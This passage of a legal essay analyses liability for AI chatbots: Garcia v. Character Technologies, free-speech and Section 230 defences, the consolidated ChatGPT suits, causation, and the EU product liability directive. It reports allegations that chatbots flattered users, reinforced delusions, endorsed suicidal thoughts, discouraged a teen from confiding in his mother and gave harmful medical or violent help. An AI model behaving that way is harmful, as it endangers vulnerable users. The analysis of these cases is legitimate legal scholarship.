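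The case settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. No appeals court reviewed the order either, because Conway refused in July 2025 to allow an early appeal, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which is weak support for the claim in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) that the case confirms courts are extending the approach they took to social media. In 2023 a state judge in Los Angeles ruled that social media platforms were not products, though she let the negligence claims against them continue.

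### The free speech defence

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. It reasoned that its characters' replies were speech, that users had a right to receive them, and that Garcia was trying to restrict that right through the courts. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* finds extensive precedent on the company's side. American judges have repeatedly dismissed suits before trial that blamed films, songs or games for a suicide or a killing.

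Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games without explaining how the two were alike. Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media companies that remove posts. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm written to remove a particular message carries out a choice that people made. She wondered whether any human being makes that choice when a company just tells a language model to remove whatever is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second case.

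FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis cursory. Goldman is scathing about it, and writes that words strung together are speech by definition, so a judge can reasonably ask only whose speech they are. He seems right. If Congress banned chatbots from criticising the president, hardly anyone would accept the excuse that no human had written the criticism, because people have an interest in reading it whoever or whatever produced it. But this interest doesn't show that every duty to protect a child is censorship.

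His other objection is that the design of an app is part of its maker's expression, and that nobody can describe the defects in a chatbot without discussing what it tells people. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes Garcia's answer that developers deliberately make their programs seem human "to obfuscate between fiction and reality". On this view, the company is responsible for deceiving users rather than for expressing an opinion.

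The distinction between design and ideas works for only some of the alleged defects. A button for reporting a problem does not change the ideas in the conversation. An age check does not change what adults can read, although Goldman considered it unconstitutional for the government to require one. Goldman's argument became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites check their visitors' ages. The characters' stuttering and their claims to be real are harder to classify, since a novelist might give a character the same habits.

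Garcia also faced a dilemma that Conway's ruling doesn't remove. The defects that have least to do with ideas, such as the missing report button, are often the ones least closely connected to the death. Sewell probably fell in love with Daenerys because of what the character wrote to him, but the more a plaintiff relies on those messages, the more her case resembles the old suits about songs and films. The lack of an age check is Garcia's best answer, because a check would have kept Sewell out of the conversation.

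### Section 230

American websites have a second defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) describes it as a law from 1996 that protects companies when people sue them over material on their platforms, such as videos, pictures, comments and advertisements. Its wording protects a site only from being treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". That term covers anyone who helped create the information.

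A chatbot that writes its own sentences fits this wording badly, because the company's program creates the information. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that a program that writes poetry or polemics does more than select other people's content, but his remark was not a ruling. Courts have said little about Section 230 and chatbots, and Conway's order in *Garcia* does not discuss it.

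The nearest guidance comes from social media cases. Mekelburg, in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, reports a California judge's view that Section 230 does not bar plaintiffs from suing over how a platform works, as long as they do not try to hold the company liable for allowing harmful posts to exist. This gives lawyers another reason to challenge a product's design. If judges allow such claims when users wrote the harmful posts, the maker of a chatbot that generated the harmful words itself should have even less protection.

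The defence would be stronger for a bot that repeats its users' words. A person who typed a slur after "repeat after me" provided every word of Tay's tweet, and Microsoft could have argued that Tay only displayed it. If Tay had blended a thousand users' remarks into a new insult, Microsoft would have helped create it. User-made characters on Character.AI are a mixed case. A user can write a character's name and description, but Garcia alleged that the character's replies depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

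### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died that April, aged 16. His parents say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide, and that it discouraged him from talking to his mother. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death among their claims.

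OpenAI denied in its answer that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had misused the product, since its terms required minors to have a parent's consent and barred users from bypassing its safeguards. It also said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

That last figure helps both sides, because it suggests that the safeguards often worked, but also that the program kept talking to a boy despite plenty of signs that he was in danger. The defence based on the terms is weaker, at least morally, because a company that lets people sign up without checking their ages can expect teenagers to do so without asking their parents.

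In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve California cases, including the Raines', as the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), or JCCP 5431. He paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' motion, which discusses eight of the cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The other three do not concern deaths, so MLex's headline is slightly wrong to call the cases wrongful death lawsuits. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

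These cases concern GPT-4o, the model whose flattery OpenAI had to correct in April 2025, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. Flattery is a useful defect for the plaintiffs to allege because it is a general tendency that came from how OpenAI scored replies, so they don't have to object to any particular opinion. But the update that OpenAI withdrew cannot have contributed to Adam Raine's death, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after he died. His parents have to show that the earlier version was already dangerous.

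The number of suits keeps growing. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over a schedule ChatGPT had allegedly drawn up for reducing her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San* reported that the families in the San Francisco cases were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. They include the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

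Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, above all to children. Their examples include help with violence and suicide, and dangerous medical advice. A state that sues over misleading safety claims may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which would make its task easier than the Raines'.

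The Florida Attorney General also named Altman as a defendant, alleging that he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment in the state. The FTC did not charge any individuals over Ashley Madison's bots. Florida will need evidence of Altman's own decisions, because running a company doesn't make someone personally liable for everything it does.

In a federal case in Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2026. It argues that it had no means of knowing the gunman's plans, and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 the widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI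 from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

When a machine receives a message, it is unusually hard to determine what the company could have known. If the gunman had told a shop assistant what he was planning, we would ask what she heard. Perhaps no employee at OpenAI read his messages, but the company had them and can run software that looks for signs of violence. Counting only what employees knew would let a company protect itself by never letting anyone look, but counting every stored message would require it to know the contents of hundreds of millions of private conversations, including many that mention violence only because they are about crime novels. It is probably fairest to ask whether a reasonably good automatic filter would have flagged the messages, and what the company did with such warnings.

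The matter is simpler when someone has warned the company directly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that a former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI told the court that it had suspended his account the day before the suit, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer accused it of refusing to do so for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

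In another ruling that month, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit against OpenAI over a man who had killed his mother and himself, as reported in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. OpenAI had asked him to do so because a similar case was pending in a state court. One of his reasons for refusing, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, was that a claim for failure to warn depends on the specific risks the defendant knew of, and a company may know that its product endangers users without knowing that it endangers others. This is narrower than the general risk that was enough for a duty of care in *Garcia*. Seeborg did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective.

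### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

Causation is the hardest issue for most of these plaintiffs. A plaintiff normally has to show that the injury would not have happened without the defect, or at least that the defect was a substantial factor in it. She also has to show that the connection is close enough to justify liability.

The epilepsy case looks simplest on the first point. If the woman followed the schedule and died of a seizure, doctors can explain how one led to the other. They can do the same for the pharmacy's customer, because ibuprofen and warfarin cause bleeding by a known mechanism. Nobody can trace a chatbot's effect on someone's state of mind in this way. Sewell Setzer was diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder, and OpenAI says Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT.

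OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, so OpenAI cannot easily deny that it foresaw such conversations. But some of these people would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, and it may have helped others stay alive.

Suppose researchers found that a flattering chatbot raised the yearly number of suicides among vulnerable users from 10 in 100,000 to 15. On the simplest assumptions, the probability that it caused any one of those deaths is

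(R − 1) / R

where R is the ratio of the two rates. With R = 1.5, the result is one third. An American plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so on these figures alone every family would lose, even though the chatbot had caused a third of the deaths. This is a gap too, but it differs from the one that Matthias described. We would know that the company's product was killing people and would not know whom.

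Besides statistics, families often have the conversations themselves. Charbel Habib told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT, and one of Mathias's paintings has a message about a "flourishing mind" on the back. This is good evidence that the chatbot influenced how Mathias thought, but it doesn't establish whether he would otherwise have lived. If the model hasn't changed, engineers could rerun a conversation under a stricter system prompt to see what the chatbot would have written, but they couldn't find out what Mathias would have done.

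The second point, about closeness, arises when somebody acts deliberately. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide unless the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody at Character Technologies had physical custody of her son, and Conway relied instead on the risk that the company had created. In the Florida State University case, the deliberate act was a crime, which is a weaker excuse when the defendant failed to take a precaution meant to prevent it, as with the landlord who ignores a broken lock. OpenAI trains its models to refuse help with violence, so it can hardly argue that it had no reason to consider that a user might attack someone.

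Claims for failure to warn also require that somebody would likely have heeded the warning. In Florida, a plaintiff who never read the label loses. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers, which was enough at that stage. Goldman asks how a warning in the app would have reached her, since the user was her son. A company could get the warning to parents by requiring their approval before a child can open an account.

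### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive counts software as a product, and Pliauskaite (2024) notes in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. A European judge therefore won't need to compare a chatbot with the Lyft app to decide whether the chatbot is a product.

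The directive may still not cover harmful information, because its introductory recitals exclude the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case against an Austrian newspaper that had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The scripted pharmacy bot's sentence about ibuprofen resembles that advice. A language model is different because people use it to work out answers, so the customer can argue that software which works out dangerous ones is itself defective. The firm might therefore do better under product liability law if an employee had typed the sentence, but the customer could then sue for negligence, which would be easy to prove if the employee had misread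 a leaflet.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Judges have to consider its foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to go on learning after release. The European Commission had proposed this last factor in 2022, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows. The recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

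Under one of the directive's exemptions, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The makers of Matthias's adaptive lift would rely on this exemption, since the lift worked properly when it left the factory and developed the fault by adapting to traffic. But the exemption does not cover defects in software, or a failure to supply updates needed for safety, while the product is still under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer counts as having control if it can send updates, as a company can for almost every chatbot it runs on its own servers. A firm that sold a copy of a program and had no means of updating it could still use the exemption.

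Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby is exempt, but a company that builds that model into a paid product is responsible for the product's defects. A company that substantially modifies another maker's product outside that maker's control also counts as a manufacturer.

A third defence applies if the manufacturer shows that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. What its own staff knew is irrelevant. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after release, the test covers the whole period of control. Member states may refuse to allow this defence.

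A defect is a lack of safety, so it makes more sense to ask whether anyone could have discovered that the bot was unsafe on questions about blood thinners than whether anyone could have predicted its exact sentence. A few hundred test questions would have revealed the problem. If the defence applied whenever the exact sentence was unpredictable, almost nothing would be left of the rule. The defence might succeed for a new kind of harm, such as an effect of years of conversation with the same companion bot that no researcher had thought to study.

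Injured people must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to hand over evidence and must presume the defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company can try to disprove either presumption. The law covers psychological harm if it is medically recognised, but not purely financial losses like Jake Moffatt's. A company cannot use its contract to avoid paying an injured person, so a term that requires users to check every answer would not defeat the pharmacy customer's claim.

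The EU had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's breach of duty and what its AI system produced. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whose losses fall outside the product directive still depend on national law.

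### Learning as a design decision

European product law now treats a machine's ability to learn as another reason to examine its design, whereas Matthias thought that ability could excuse the maker. California takes a similar position on all kinds of AI. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company may still dispute causation or argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. The law therefore still allows most of OpenAI's arguments in the cases over Adam Raine and the Florida State University shooting.

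How a bot gets its words still affects which defences an American company can use. If people at Character Technologies had written Daenerys's lines, the company would have had a good free speech defence, because the lines would have resembled those in a novel or film. If the bot had only passed on what other users typed, Section 230 might have protected the company. Neither defence clearly covers a model that composes its own sentences. The maker therefore has the weakest defences where it had the least control over the words, which is nearly the opposite of what Matthias's argument would suggest.

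Both European and American law can also require a careful company to pay. Suppose a software firm took every reasonable precaution, but a false answer from its bot still harmed a customer. Salge and Berente would excuse the developers, and a negligence claim would probably fail. Under strict liability the customer could still win if the bot was less safe than she was entitled to expect, and the judgment would not mean that anyone at the firm had done wrong. Making the firm pay seems fair because it earned money from the bot and can insure itself or raise its prices, while the customer can do little about a risk she doesn't know of.

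Nissenbaum's warning that liability can displace accountability applies here too. The settlement in *Garcia* ended the case before a trial could establish how Character Technologies designed its app, what its staff knew about teenage users and why it had no age check. Parents whose children still use such apps would have benefited from the answers. The state suits may reveal more, since an attorney general has less reason than a grieving family to settle quietly.
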